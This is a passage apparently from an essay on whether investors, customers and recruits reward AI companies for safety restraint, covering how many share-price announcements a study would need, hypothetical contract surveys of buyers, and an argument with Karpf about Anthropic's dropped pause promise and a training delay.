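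Researchers could learn more from share prices if they had many more announcements to study. If a typical AI company's shares move by an unexplained 5% a day, researchers can't detect a 1% effect from one announcement. The average over *n* separate announcements is uncertain by about 2 × 5% / √*n*, so even a hundred would only just be enough to detect it. To study customers, researchers could offer corporate buyers pairs of hypothetical contracts that differ in price, quality and the supplier's record of delays, then estimate what discount buyers treat as equivalent to a delay.

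Figures like these would settle only part of the argument with Karpf, which is whether companies still restrain themselves when restraint conflicts with revenue. Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February, which supports his prediction that they won't, and the training delay in November counts somewhat against it. But investors, customers and recruits reward only what they care about themselves. Someone who could die in an AI-assisted attack but owns no shares and buys no software has no influence on the race to the top, however well it works.
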